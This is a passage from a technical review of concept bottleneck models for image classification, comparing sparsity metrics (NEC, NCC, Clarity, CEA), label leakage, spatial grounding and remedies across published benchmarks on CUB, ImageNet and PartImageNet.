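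| Concept | Cardinal | Summer tanager | Scarlet tanager |
|---|---|---|---|
| red breast | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| crest | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| black wing | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| black face mask | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| red bill | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonzero weights | 3 | 1 | 2 |

NEC is (3 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 2, although K is 5 and the model compares all three totals to make a prediction.

To reach a chosen NEC, Srivastava and colleagues train a series of heads with progressively weaker penalties. They take the head whose NEC is closest to the target and set its smallest weights to zero until its NEC matches the target. The target is an average, so a few classes use more concepts than the rest.

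### Accuracy at a fixed NEC

The team compared four CBMs at NEC = 5 and also averaged each model's accuracy over NEC values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. As a control, they trained the same kind of sparse head on an untrained concept layer with random weights. All models in the table use the same CLIP backbone. Each cell gives accuracy at NEC = 5, then the average.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CUB |
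|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 67.6% / 77.5% | 18.0% / 39.6% | 25.4% / 40.1% |
| LM4CV | 53.7% / 69.0% | 3.8% / 26.7% | 3.6% / 15.3% |
| LaBo | 78.7% / 82.1% | 24.3% / 45.5% | 42.0% / 59.3% |
| LF-CBM | 84.1% / 85.4% | 52.9% / 62.2% | 31.4% / 52.7% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% / 88.6% | 59.7% / 62.7% | 60.4% / 66.0% |

VLG-CBM has the highest accuracy throughout, and its lead is largest when NEC is low. On ImageNet it is seven points ahead of LF-CBM at NEC = 5 but less than one point ahead on average. LF-CBM's ImageNet average matches its CIFAR-100 average to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. On all three datasets, raising NEC helps random concepts much more than it helps VLG-CBM, so VLG-CBM's trained concept layer is easier to tell from a random one when NEC is low.

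### Does a small NEC control leakage?

Srivastava and colleagues argue that it does, because the accuracy of random concepts falls quickly as NEC falls. They conclude that accuracy at NEC = 5 is a good measure of the meaningful information in a concept layer. Their own results with other backbones weaken this claim. For CUB they used a ResNet-18 already trained to classify the 200 species, and for ImageNet they used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

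| Model | CUB, NEC = 5 | CUB, average | ImageNet, NEC = 5 | ImageNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 68.9% | 73.4% | 41.5% | 62.0% |
| LF-CBM | 53.5% | 69.1% | 60.3% | 67.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.0% |

On CUB, random concepts at NEC = 5 kept about 90% of the original network's 76.7% accuracy and beat LF-CBM's named concepts by 15 points. High accuracy at NEC = 5 therefore doesn't show that a model's concepts are meaningful.

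The backbone probably explains most of this. Training on bird species groups photographs of the same species close together in feature space, so even a random direction separates some species from others. There are also about 290 billion ways to pick five concepts from 512, and training the sparse head looks for a combination that suits each species. The limit of five applies to each class separately, so with 200 species the head has 1,000 nonzero weights, enough to use all 512 random scores.

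A small NEC keeps the list of concepts for each class short, but how much it reduces leakage depends on the backbone. On CUB at NEC = 5, VLG-CBM was 35 points more accurate than random concepts with the CLIP backbone, but only seven points more accurate with the bird-trained one. Accuracy at NEC = 5 is therefore hard to interpret without a random-concept control on the same backbone.

VLG-CBM's accuracy on CUB hardly changes between NEC = 5 and the average. Leakage from its class-dependent labels is a likelier explanation than very efficient concepts. In the random-word test by De Santis and colleagues, the model came close to the original network's accuracy with one or two concepts per prediction. When they labelled every concept in every image instead, accuracy fell substantially and again depended on the number of concepts per prediction. Real concepts then beat random words only slightly,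 and only when each prediction used few concepts.

### Why LM4CV does badly under NEC

LM4CV, which searches for a small concept set, reached 60.3% accuracy on CUB with 32 concepts in tests by Yan and colleagues. But when the number of effective concepts (NEC) is limited, it is less accurate than random concepts on every dataset in the comparison.

LM4CV's evaluation limits the total number of concepts (K), while Srivastava and colleagues limit the average number used per class (NEC). LM4CV's head is dense, so its NEC equals K, and at NEC = 5 the whole model has only five concepts to separate CUB's 200 species. A sparse model at NEC = 5 also has 1,000 nonzero weights, but they can be spread over hundreds of concepts. LM4CV's 32-concept model would have an NEC of 32, just outside the range that Srivastava and colleagues averaged over.

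Srivastava and colleagues consider a dense head inefficient because each class has to use concepts that are irrelevant to it. This objection is fair for someone who reads one explanation at a time, but someone who wants to check every concept in the model might prefer LM4CV's 32 concepts to several hundred. NEC measures the sparsity of the head and K measures the size of the vocabulary, so neither metric covers both concerns.

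### Cutting an explanation down after training

A designer could instead train the head without a sparsity limit and show users only the five most important concepts. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether those five concepts account for the prediction. On CUB, they kept the five largest weights for each class, set the others to zero, and counted how many predictions changed.

| Model | Predictions changed |
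|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, trained at NEC = 5 | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

Only VLG-CBM was trained with a limit. Its classes already had about five nonzero weights each, so there was almost nothing to remove, and 0.12% is about seven photographs. The test therefore isn't evidence that VLG-CBM's concepts are better than the other models', but it does show that a top-five list can be a poor account of a model trained without a limit. In one LaBo explanation, the top five concepts contributed 0.02 each, and the rest contributed 41.25 in total.

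Retraining the other models at NEC = 5 nearly removed the unexplained remainder in the examples the team examined, but the explanations could still be wrong. At NEC = 5, LaBo explained one prediction with "often forming flocks with other goldfinches", which a photograph of a single bird can't show.

Du, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, let training adjust the sparsity. A small network computes each concept's head weights from its CLIP text vector, so users can replace the concept list without building a new head. A function called sparsemax then subtracts a threshold ξ from a class's raw weights s_j and replaces negative results with zero:

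w_j = max(s_j − ξ, 0), with ξ chosen so that Σ_j w_j = τ

Suppose the raw weights are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. With τ = 1, the threshold is 0.4 and the new weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With τ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 and the new weights are 0.1, 0 and 0. A lower τ leaves fewer concepts. The paper's main text states the reverse, but its algorithm works this way. Training starts with a high τ and lowers it, so the model learns from many concepts before it has to rely on a few.

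With a ResNet-50 backbone, sparsemax was more accurate than simply keeping the 30 strongest concepts on CUB (63.9% compared with 51.0%) and ImageNet (66.3% compared with 61.5%), but slightly less accurate on Places365 (49.1% compared with 49.9%). Raising the number of effective concepts (NEC) from about 30 to 50, to 100 and then to the full concept set improved accuracy only slightly, with the clearest gain on Places365.

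### Counting the concepts that contribute to an image

NEC counts the concepts a class might need across all its images, which can be many more than any one image needs. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes both peeled fruit and plants in fields. Suppose the class has a weight of 1 for each of six concepts, three that suit sliced fruit ("yellow rings", "plate" and "juice") and three that suit a growing plant ("spiky leaves", "soil" and "rough skin"). NEC counts all six, although each photograph shows only three.

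De Santis and colleagues therefore propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For an image and a class r, the contribution of concept j is u_j = |c_j · W_rj|, the absolute value of its score times its weight. The count for that image and class is

the smallest n for which (sum of the n largest u_j) ≥ τ · Σ_j u_j

NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes. The team sets τ to 0.95, so the counted concepts make up at least 95% of the total contribution. In the pineapple example, a photograph of slices on a plate might have standardised scores of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.8 for the first three concepts and −0.1 for each of the others. The three largest contributions account for 97% of the total of 10.1, so the count is 3.

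If τ is 1, NCC equals NEC unless a score is exactly zero. At 0.95, NCC is less strict, because the uncounted 5% can determine the prediction when two classes have similar totals. NCC also averages over classes the model did not predict, so an explanation of the predicted class may use more or fewer concepts than the NCC value.

The extra freedom is most useful when there are few classes. With three classes, NEC = 5 lets a model use at most 15 concepts. On the seven skin lesion classes, De Santis and colleagues' Mechanistic CBM used 29 concepts at NEC = 5 and 47 at NCC = 5, and its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.8%. On CUB and ImageNet, the gain was about one percentage point.

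The next table compares models at the same NCC. Each cell gives accuracy at NCC = 5, then average accuracy over NCC levels from 5 to 30. For VLG-CBM, the table uses the version that labels every concept in every image, which would have taken about 300 days of GPU time on ImageNet.

| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM, larger backbone | 48.1% / 66.2% | 43.9% / 56.1% | 60.2% / 70.0% |
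| LF-CBM | 58.1% / 71.1% | 61.4% / 67.6% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| VLG-CBM, all concepts labelled | 69.1% / 72.3% | 64.6% / 72.6% | not feasible |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% / 74.2% | 72.8% / 75.5% | 72.2% / 73.6% |
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

Mechanistic CBM at NCC = 5 was three to seven percentage points less accurate than the original classifier. Raising NCC closed only part of the gap.

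Accuracy seems to depend more on having good concepts when each prediction uses few of them. When InternVL3.5 replaced GPT-4.1 for naming and labelling, average accuracy on ImageNet fell by about five points, from 73.6% to 68.8%, but accuracy at NCC = 5 fell by 15 points, from 72.2% to 56.8%. The InternVL3.5 version also had fewer concepts (1,768 instead of 2,648), so label quality may not explain the whole difference.

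On CUB, Mechanistic CBM's real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words when the number of contributing concepts (NCC) was 3 to 5, but the two had similar accuracy from about 10 upwards. Even at low NCC, random words were far more accurate than chance, and De Santis and colleagues accept that limiting NCC does not eliminate leakage.

### Choosing concepts for each image

A model can also switch concepts on and off for each image before the head uses them. *Clarity* tests models that do this with a gate for each concept. The gate z_j depends on CLIP's image vector v:

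z_j = 1 if σ(a_j · v) > threshold, and 0 otherwise

where a_j is a learned vector. The total for class r is then Σ_j z_j c_j W_rj. Training chooses the gates to predict the class while penalising the number of open ones. The team then freezes the gates and retrains the head at several thresholds.

In such a model, the number of concepts used per class can differ widely from the number used per image. With 312 concepts, 11 open gates and no zero weights in the head, NEC is 312 but only 11 concepts affect the prediction for a given image. With a sparse head, the number per image is the larger one. Mechanistic CBM at NEC = 5 on CUB has nonzero weights for 253 different concepts, and all 253 can affect which species is predicted because the model uses every score for every photograph.

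The team tested the gates on CUB with two kinds of concept score, CLIP similarity and the output of a layer trained on the dataset's attribute labels. They used the labels for individual photographs rather than the majority vote for each species. Precision is the share of open concepts that are present according to those labels. The Bernoulli method learns a probability that each gate is open, while the ℓ0 method penalises an estimate of the number of open gates. The table shows the number of open gates, calculated from the reported share of closed ones.

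| Scores and gates | Species accuracy | Open concepts | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained layer, Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |
| Trained layer, ℓ0 | 80.0% | 49 | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| CLIP, Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| CLIP, ℓ0 | 83.2% | 51 | 15.3% | 0.33 |

The most accurate model had the least accurate explanations, with only about one in seven of its open concepts present in the image. Choosing concepts at random would not do much worse, since the two birds the paper shows as examples had 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, or about 9%. The first and third models have similar species accuracy and similarly short explanations, but the first gets about three times as many of its concepts right.

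Using a short list of concepts for each image doesn't guarantee against leakage either, because the gates can leak information. They depend on the whole image and are trained to predict the species. There are 48,516 ways to open just two of 312 gates, so the choice of concepts could identify any of 200 species, whatever the concepts mean. This may partly explain why the gated model with 11 open concepts was more accurate than one that always kept the 32 highest scores (77.5% compared with 60.7%), although their precision was almost the same.

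### Combining accuracy and length in one score

The last column of that table is the paper's own measure, the harmonic mean of three shares:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

Sparsity is the share of concepts that are switched off. The harmonic mean is low if any of its three values is low, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts. The measure requires attribute labels for individual images, which few datasets have.

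Clarity also changes little with the length of the explanation. Using 51 concepts instead of 11 gives a user almost five times as many to read, but lowers sparsity only from 0.966 to 0.837. If precision and accuracy stayed the same, the best model's clarity would fall only from 0.72 to 0.69.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose concept-efficient accuracy (CEA), which needs no concept labels:

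CEA = accuracy / (log_k K)^β, where k = ⌈log₂ M⌉

Here k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could give each of M classes a different code, and the team sets β to 0.25. For 200 species, k is 8, and a model with 70% accuracy has a CEA of 58.9% with 64 concepts, 53.2% with 512 and 49.5% with 4,096. CEA depends on the size of the whole concept set, so a sparse head and a dense one with the same accuracy get the same score. The penalty is also mild, since going from 512 to 4,096 concepts lowers CEA by less than four points.

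Their model, PS-CBM, merges concepts that have nearly identical patterns of CLIP scores across images and assigns the merged concept to all the classes involved. It also limits how many concepts can belong to only one class. Across 11 datasets, these were the averages for PS-CBM and three other models:

| Model | Accuracy | Concepts in the set | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 72.9% | 718 | 55.2% |
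| DN-CBM | 77.3% | 8,192 | 53.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 75.2% | 732 | 57.0% |
| PS-CBM | 78.3% | 545 | 59.0% |

PS-CBM was also more accurate than a linear probe on the same features, which averaged 76.3%. But its labels can leak the class because, as in VLG-CBM, a concept can count as present only in images of the classes assigned to it. Accuracy rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues allowed one exclusive concept per class instead of none, and levelled off after two. A classifier might need only one distinctive property per class, but label leakage would produce the same pattern.

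### How many concepts can people use?

*Clarity* summarises *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) as finding that large concept sets can make a CBM unintelligible to people, and that users prefer explanations with only a handful of concepts. This supports a small limit, but not specifically the limit of five that Srivastava and colleagues chose.

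The human study of VLG-CBM doesn't test how many concepts a prediction should use either, because it compared lists of equal length. For each of 200 images, three crowdworkers compared the top five concepts from VLG-CBM with the top five from another model. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means the two explanations are equally reasonable, VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against LF-CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV, a modest preference for VLG-CBM in both cases.

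The form of the concepts may matter as well as their number. On CUB, 23.1% of the top-five contributions in LF-CBM came from absent concepts, such as "NOT dark wingtips", compared with 0.56% in VLG-CBM. Srivastava and colleagues consider such negative statements less informative, and five of them together could describe many birds.

In the *Clarity* study, 50 people each saw 30 images with the active concepts and their contributions, and judged whether the model had classified the image correctly. The team averaged these judgements into a trust score for each model and correlated it with the model's other scores:

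| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Species accuracy | −0.47 |

The reported p-values imply that the correlations cover only eight models, too few to show that clarity predicts trust better than precision alone. The correlations for sparsity and accuracy were not statistically significant, and in a regression that included both clarity and sparsity, sparsity had almost no additional effect. The correctness of the listed concepts seems to have mattered more to participants than their number, although the study did not vary the number for a fixed model.

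The trust score in this study also measures only whether participants believed a prediction was right, not how often that belief was correct. Participants tended to trust the more accurate models less. A short list of correct concepts can make a wrong prediction convincing, so a test of how many concepts people can use would also need to measure whether they catch the model's mistakes.

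## Do concept scores carry only what their names say?

A concept score can fail to match its name in two ways. It may contain label information that the named concept does not, which is called leakage, or it may depend on a part of the image that doesn't show the concept. Either failure can occur alone. A "crest" score computed only from the crest might also encode the crest's exact shape, which helps identify the species. A yes-or-no answer for "black wing" can't encode such detail, but the model might have based it on the bird's head.

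In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage by showing that the scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" revealed whether other digits were odd or even. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues demonstrated the other failure that year in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. According to Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, the maps for concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour covered the whole bird instead of the wing or the leg. Those maps were individual examples, so they could not show how common the problem was.

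### Measuring leakage one concept at a time

Alshami and colleagues measure leakage in CBM-Bench with concept-to-label leakage (CTL), which Parisini and colleagues proposed in 2025. For concept j it is

CTL_j = max(0, I(c_j; y)/H(y) − I(c*_j; y)/H(y))

Here c_j is the predicted score, c*_j is the true concept, and H(y) is the uncertainty of the label. A model's leakage is the average over its concepts.

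Suppose a dataset has four equally common species, so H(y) is 2 bits. Cardinals and blue jays have crests, and robins and crows do not. Knowing whether a bird has a crest halves the options and so provides 1 bit, or 0.5 of H(y). Suppose the "crest" score is always 0.95 for cardinals, 0.8 for blue jays and 0.1 for robins and crows. The score is then enough to identify a cardinal or a blue jay, but not to tell a robin from a crow. It provides 1.5 bits on average, or 0.75 of H(y), so CTL is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Concept accuracy is still 100%, because every score is on the correct side of 0.5.

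CTL compares amounts of information, regardless of what the information is about. If the "crest" score were high for cardinals and crows and low for the other two species, it would also provide 1 bit, so CTL would be zero even though the score doesn't detect crests. A low CTL is therefore meaningful only if concept accuracy is also good.

### PartImageNet: accurate labels from insufficient concepts

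Alshami and colleagues trained six supervised CBMs with ResNet-50 backbones on CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. Each table cell gives label accuracy, then concept accuracy, both averaged over three training runs. "Matrix" means the covariance matrix of a stochastic CBM.

| Model | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, autoregressive | 72% / 96% | 9% / 98% | 58% / 97% |
| Hard, stochastic, one matrix | 73% / 96% | 10% / 98% | 52% / 96% |
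| Hard, stochastic, matrix per image | 73% / 96% | 10% / 98% | 70% / 96% |
| Ordinary soft CBM | 70% / 95% | 71% / 99% | 80% / 96% |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 73% / 96% | 75% / 98% | 81% / 96% |
| Minimal CBM | 74% / 72% | 72% / 98% | 83% / 77% |
| Standard network | 73% | 77% | 89% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and many classes share the same parts, so even a classifier trained on the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. The hard models came close to this, while the soft models were nearly as accurate as the standard network. The ordinary soft CBM passes 40 scores to its head, and 99% of its concept predictions were right, so most of its 71% label accuracy must come from differences between scores that count as the same yes-or-no answer.

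The CTL results suggest a smaller problem. Hard models had almost no leakage on any dataset, and soft models had more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. But Alshami and colleagues say one might have expected the soft models to leak more, and suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limited the leakage. This explanation is doubtful because concept accuracy measures only which side of the threshold a score is on, so the score can still vary with the class, as the crest example shows.

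CTL averages over single concepts, so it can also be small when the scores jointly carry a lot of extra label information. With 158 equally common classes, H(y) is about 7.3 bits. If each of the 40 scores contained 0.18 bits of extra label information, CTL would be only 0.025, but the scores together would contain the full 7.3 bits if their information did not overlap. Real scores overlap, so each would need to contain more than 0.18 bits on average to reach that total.

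Two scores can together reveal the label even when neither does alone. Suppose all images of two classes show both a wheel and a door, and each score is 0.8 or 0.9 at random. In one class the two scores are always equal, and in the other they always differ. CTL is zero for both concepts, but anyone who sees both scores can identify the class. A linear head could not use this pattern, but a head with a hidden layer could.

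### Shuffling the concept labels

Testing the whole concept layer avoids this problem. Park retrained several models on shuffled concept labels. The shuffled labels are still realistic combinations of concepts but no longer describe the images, so any accuracy above chance (1% on CIFAR-100) counts as leakage.

With shuffled concept labels, accuracy fell to 1.0% for both the hard CBM and Park's model, which is also hard, and to 5.0% for a stochastic CBM. LF-CBM, which trains its concept layer to match CLIP's scores, reached 65.3% with shuffled labels and 64.8% with correct ones. Its units probably became arbitrary directions in the backbone's feature space, and with 892 concepts these can preserve most of the features, as random concept sets do.

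Park had to switch off LF-CBM's quality filter for this test because the filter would have removed every concept. A user who left it on would notice that something was wrong. The result shows that the head can work without meaningful concepts, but not how much it relies on their meaning when the labels are correct.

In a second test, Park trained the models on correct labels and then gave them the correct concept values. The hard CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 62.0% to 75.1% when it received every value. LF-CBM's accuracy fell, dropping from 86.7% to 77.8% on CIFAR-10 after Park replaced 50 of the 143 concept scores. Part of this loss may come from the procedure. LF-CBM has no yes-or-no concepts, so Park replaced each score with the average score of the training images that had the same label for that concept. This removes legitimate differences in concept strength as well as leaked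 information.

A model can pass the shuffling test and still leak, because shuffling also breaks any link between the concept labels and the classes. For example, a concept that can appear only in images of one class would no longer identify that class after shuffling.

### Does the evidence come from the right place?

Alshami and colleagues measured spatial grounding with the energy pointing game, which calculates the share of positive contributions in a concept's attribution map that lies inside the region annotated for that concept. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the six models for three attribution methods.

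| Attribution method | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.26–0.40 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53–0.68 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Input × gradient | 0.22–0.29 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.05–0.06 |

On the two part datasets, at least three quarters of the evidence lay outside the right region with every method the team used. Low scores on Pascal-Part may partly reflect small parts, though, since evidence spread evenly over an image would score only 0.05 for a part that covers 5% of it. The measure is also a poor guide to which model is best grounded, because the model rankings from Grad-CAM and input × gradient on Pascal-Part had a correlation of −0.37.

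Changing the image gives more direct evidence. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) built a test called SUB from synthetic bird images that replace one attribute of a bird with another. A model should report the inserted attribute and stop reporting the removed one. Alshami and colleagues ran their CUB models on it:

| Model | Reported the inserted attribute | Still reported the removed attribute |
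|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft CBM | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| CEM | 32.6% | 47.7% |
| Minimal CBM | 32.9% | 41.1% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 33.9% | 49.8% |
| Hard, stochastic, one matrix | 30.7% | 48.9% |
| Hard, stochastic, matrix per image | 33.9% | 47.9% |

Every model predicted the removed attribute more often than the one actually in the image. Alshami and colleagues think the models recognise the species and then predict its usual attributes, and the result fits that interpretation. Hard concepts did not help. The use of synthetic images would not by itself explain why the models predicted the missing attribute more often, although such images may be harder to read than photographs.

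### Purity and intervention risk

CBM-Bench also measures purity, which is whether each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. The distance between a true concept and a predicted one is the variation of information,

VI = H(c* | c) + H(c | c*)

and the agreement between them is 1/(1 + VI). Purity is the gap between the best and second-best agreement, averaged over the true concepts. If the "crest" score has a VI of 0.25 with true crests and the next-best score has a VI of 1, the agreements are 0.8 and 0.5, and the gap is 0.3.

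Hard models had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets. However, purity can be low even when a model detects every concept perfectly. If exactly the same birds had crests and red bills, perfect detectors for the two concepts would agree equally well with "crest", and the gap would be zero. Purity also doesn't depend on whether the best-matching score has the right name, so swapping two names would leave it unchanged.

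Alshami and colleagues combine the three measures into a single intervention risk:

risk = CTL + (1 − grounding) + (1 − purity)

Soft models were generally more accurate than hard models, sometimes by a wide margin, but had higher risk. The team calls the risk score a heuristic and computes it without making any actual corrections. Leakage also adds little to the score when CTL is small, and the PartImageNet calculation shows that CTL can be small even when the concept scores jointly identify the class. For example, with a CTL of 0.05, grounding of 0.3 and purity of 0.4, leakage contributes only 0.05 to a risk of 1.35.

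### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Saralajew and colleagues examined both failures on CUB. They first looked at the concept labels, which are identical for all birds of a species and agree with the original annotations of individual photographs on about 82% of image-concept pairs. A readout that scores well above 82% on the standard labels is therefore probably predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. The threshold isn't exact, because a single crowdworker annotated each photograph and some of the disagreements are annotation mistakes.

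They then trained classifiers on the original annotations alone. The best one identified the species of 37.5% of the test birds, whereas CBMs on CUB often exceed 70%. Because the annotations are noisy, 37.5% is a rough reference, not a limit, but the gap is large enough to raise the question of where CBMs get the rest of their accuracy.

One possibility is that the label prediction bypasses the concept scores. The team trained a new linear classifier on each model's scores, and another on the scores after rounding them to yes or no:

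| Model and concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From soft scores | From yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Joint CBM, photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With photograph labels, the CEM's scores alone leave out information that adds 15 points of accuracy. A classifier on the CEM's concept embeddings recovered all 15 points, reaching 68.6%. With species labels, rounding the scores barely changed accuracy, because the yes-or-no answers already describe the species.

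Even without a bypass, species information can enter the scores themselves. To find out how, Saralajew and colleagues built a model in which they could restrict four parts of the design:

- **The area each feature covers.** A ResNet-50 feature can depend on most or all of the image. A BagNet feature depends only on a small patch, such as 33 × 33 pixels.
- **Shared features.** Each concept can have its own projection of the backbone's features, instead of sharing one with all the others.
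- **Scoring.** A dot product grows with the length of the feature vector, so one long vector can raise many concept scores at once. Cosine similarity removes this effect.
- **The training signal.** The concept layer can train on concept labels only, or on the species label as well.

The score of concept j is the highest cosine similarity between its learned vector p_j and its projected features z_j at any location (u, v) in the image:

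s_j = max over (u, v) of cos(z_j(u, v), p_j)

A linear classifier on the frozen scores then measured how much species information they contain. All models in the table used cosine scoring and species-level concept labels.

| Backbone | Projections | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | separate | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| ResNet-50 | shared | concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
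| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | separate | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | separate | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | separate | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | shared | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | separate | concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Limiting features to 33-pixel patches had the largest effect, lowering species accuracy by 29 points and concept accuracy by about five. Smaller patches lowered concept accuracy further, because a few pixels don't show a bird's shape or a wing pattern. Separate projections improved both species and concept accuracy in this design. Adding the species label to training raised species accuracy by 12 points but lowered concept accuracy by 20.

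The experiment did not isolate the effect of scoring. In a separate test on an ordinary CBM, normalising the vectors stopped many concepts from reaching extreme scores at once, but species accuracy collapsed.

The fully restricted model's 42.8% is close to the 37.5% reference, and Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign that the restrictions block the main ways extra information gets in. The comparison is loose because the restricted model learned from species labels and the reference classifier from photograph labels. With photograph labels, the same restricted model reached only 25.2%. The team acknowledges that changing the backbone may also alter more than the patch size. Still, the results make it hard to attribute most of the ResNet-50 model's 72% to the named concepts.

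Using small patches did not ensure that each concept score came from the right part of the bird. With species labels, the patch with the strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head, which is distinctive, to predict body, wing and tail concepts. With photograph labels, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

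The team also blurred the part that a concept describes and measured the change in its score. In the restricted model, the score fell by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.36 more than when they blurred random areas. In a CEM, it fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than for random areas, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

### Remedies and what they cost

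Hard concepts greatly reduce the leakage that CTL measures, but how much they lower accuracy depends on the concept set. In CBM-Bench, they lower it by almost nothing on CUB and by more than 60 points on PartImageNet. The benefit on CUB is also small, because yes-or-no answers trained on species labels identify the species nearly as well as soft scores do. The substitution test shows that hard models can also use evidence from the wrong place.

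The minimal CBM, from Almudévar and colleagues, keeps real-valued scores but penalises everything in them except the concept. If z_j is the score, x the image and c_j the true concept, the aim is

I(z_j; x | c_j) = 0

so that the image reveals nothing more about the score once the concept is known. For a yes-or-no concept, the method adds random noise to each score during training and penalises its squared distance from a fixed target, 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". If two birds with crests have raw scores of 2.1 and 3.9, the penalty pulls both towards 3, which removes the difference that a head could exploit. It also removes differences in confidence. A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty.

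The team tested the method partly on MPI3D and Shapes3D, two image sets in which properties such as colour, position and shape vary separately. They used the object's shape as the label and left some of the other properties off the concept list. The first number in each cell is the share of uncertainty about the unlisted properties that the whole concept layer removes beyond what the true concepts reveal. The second is label accuracy.

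| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1% / 99.9% | 18.1% / 100% | 3.8% / 77.6% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7% / 92.7% | 2.5% / 100% | 3.4% / 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 2.8% / 77.4% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0% / 24.9% | 0.0% / 30.1% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

With high γ, the extra information disappeared on the two synthetic sets, and label accuracy fell to about the level of hard models (24% and 30%). Almudévar and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because the listed concepts contain little information about shape. Concept accuracy barely changed; on CUB it fell from 96.3% to 95.8%. The method had less effect on CIFAR-10, where the figure fell only from 18.5% for the ordinary CBM to 17.6%.

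The Shapes3D result at low γ shows that a leakage measure can miss some leakage. The concept layer contained little information about the unlisted properties, the colours of the floor and wall, but it still predicted the shape perfectly. The scores must therefore have retained information about the label itself, which the measure did not cover.

A minimal CBM therefore needs a strong enough penalty to limit leakage. The minimal CBM in CBM-Bench still leaked heavily, reaching 72% accuracy on PartImageNet, where the true concepts support only about 12%. Its concept accuracy on CUB was also 72%, far below the 96% that Almudévar and colleagues report, and the reason is unclear.

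Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, change the head instead of the scores. They argue that the link between a concept and a label is often closer to a step than a straight line, and that a linear head compensates by adding irrelevant concepts whose scores happen to correlate with those of relevant ones. Their head learns a curve for each concept, and in theory that curve is flat for any concept that adds nothing to the rest.

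To test this, Bénard and colleagues added decoy concepts made from noise and the scores of real concepts. At NEC = 5, decoys made up 72% of the concepts that a sparse linear head selected on ImageNet, but only 3.8% of those the new head selected. On CUB, the shares were 72% and 24%. The new head was much more accurate than the linear head on ImageNet (60.5% vs. 41.2%) but less accurate on CUB (40.4% vs. 44.1%), which has few images per class. The method addresses leakage between concepts, but they acknowledge that a relevant concept's score can still contain extra label information.

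For scores that depend on the wrong part of the image, the most direct remedy is to train on the right part. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, do this with an evidence-aligned CBM. It computes a value for each concept at every location p in the image and averages them:

s_j = average over p of (w_j · F(p) + b_j)

F(p) is the feature vector at location p, and w_j and b_j are learned. Because the score is an average, a user can see how much each location contributed. Besides the usual concept and class losses, training has three objectives that use annotated regions:

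- The features inside a concept's region must match that concept's weights w_j better than those of other concepts.
- The contributions must be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
- Disrupting the region must lower the score more than disrupting another part of the same object.

The team counted a hit when a 90 × 90 pixel window centred on the strongest evidence for a concept overlapped the correct region. The table compares the evidence-aligned CBM with the best of 12 other CBMs on each dataset and with a version trained without the three objectives. PACO-LVIS contains photographs of everyday objects with labelled parts.

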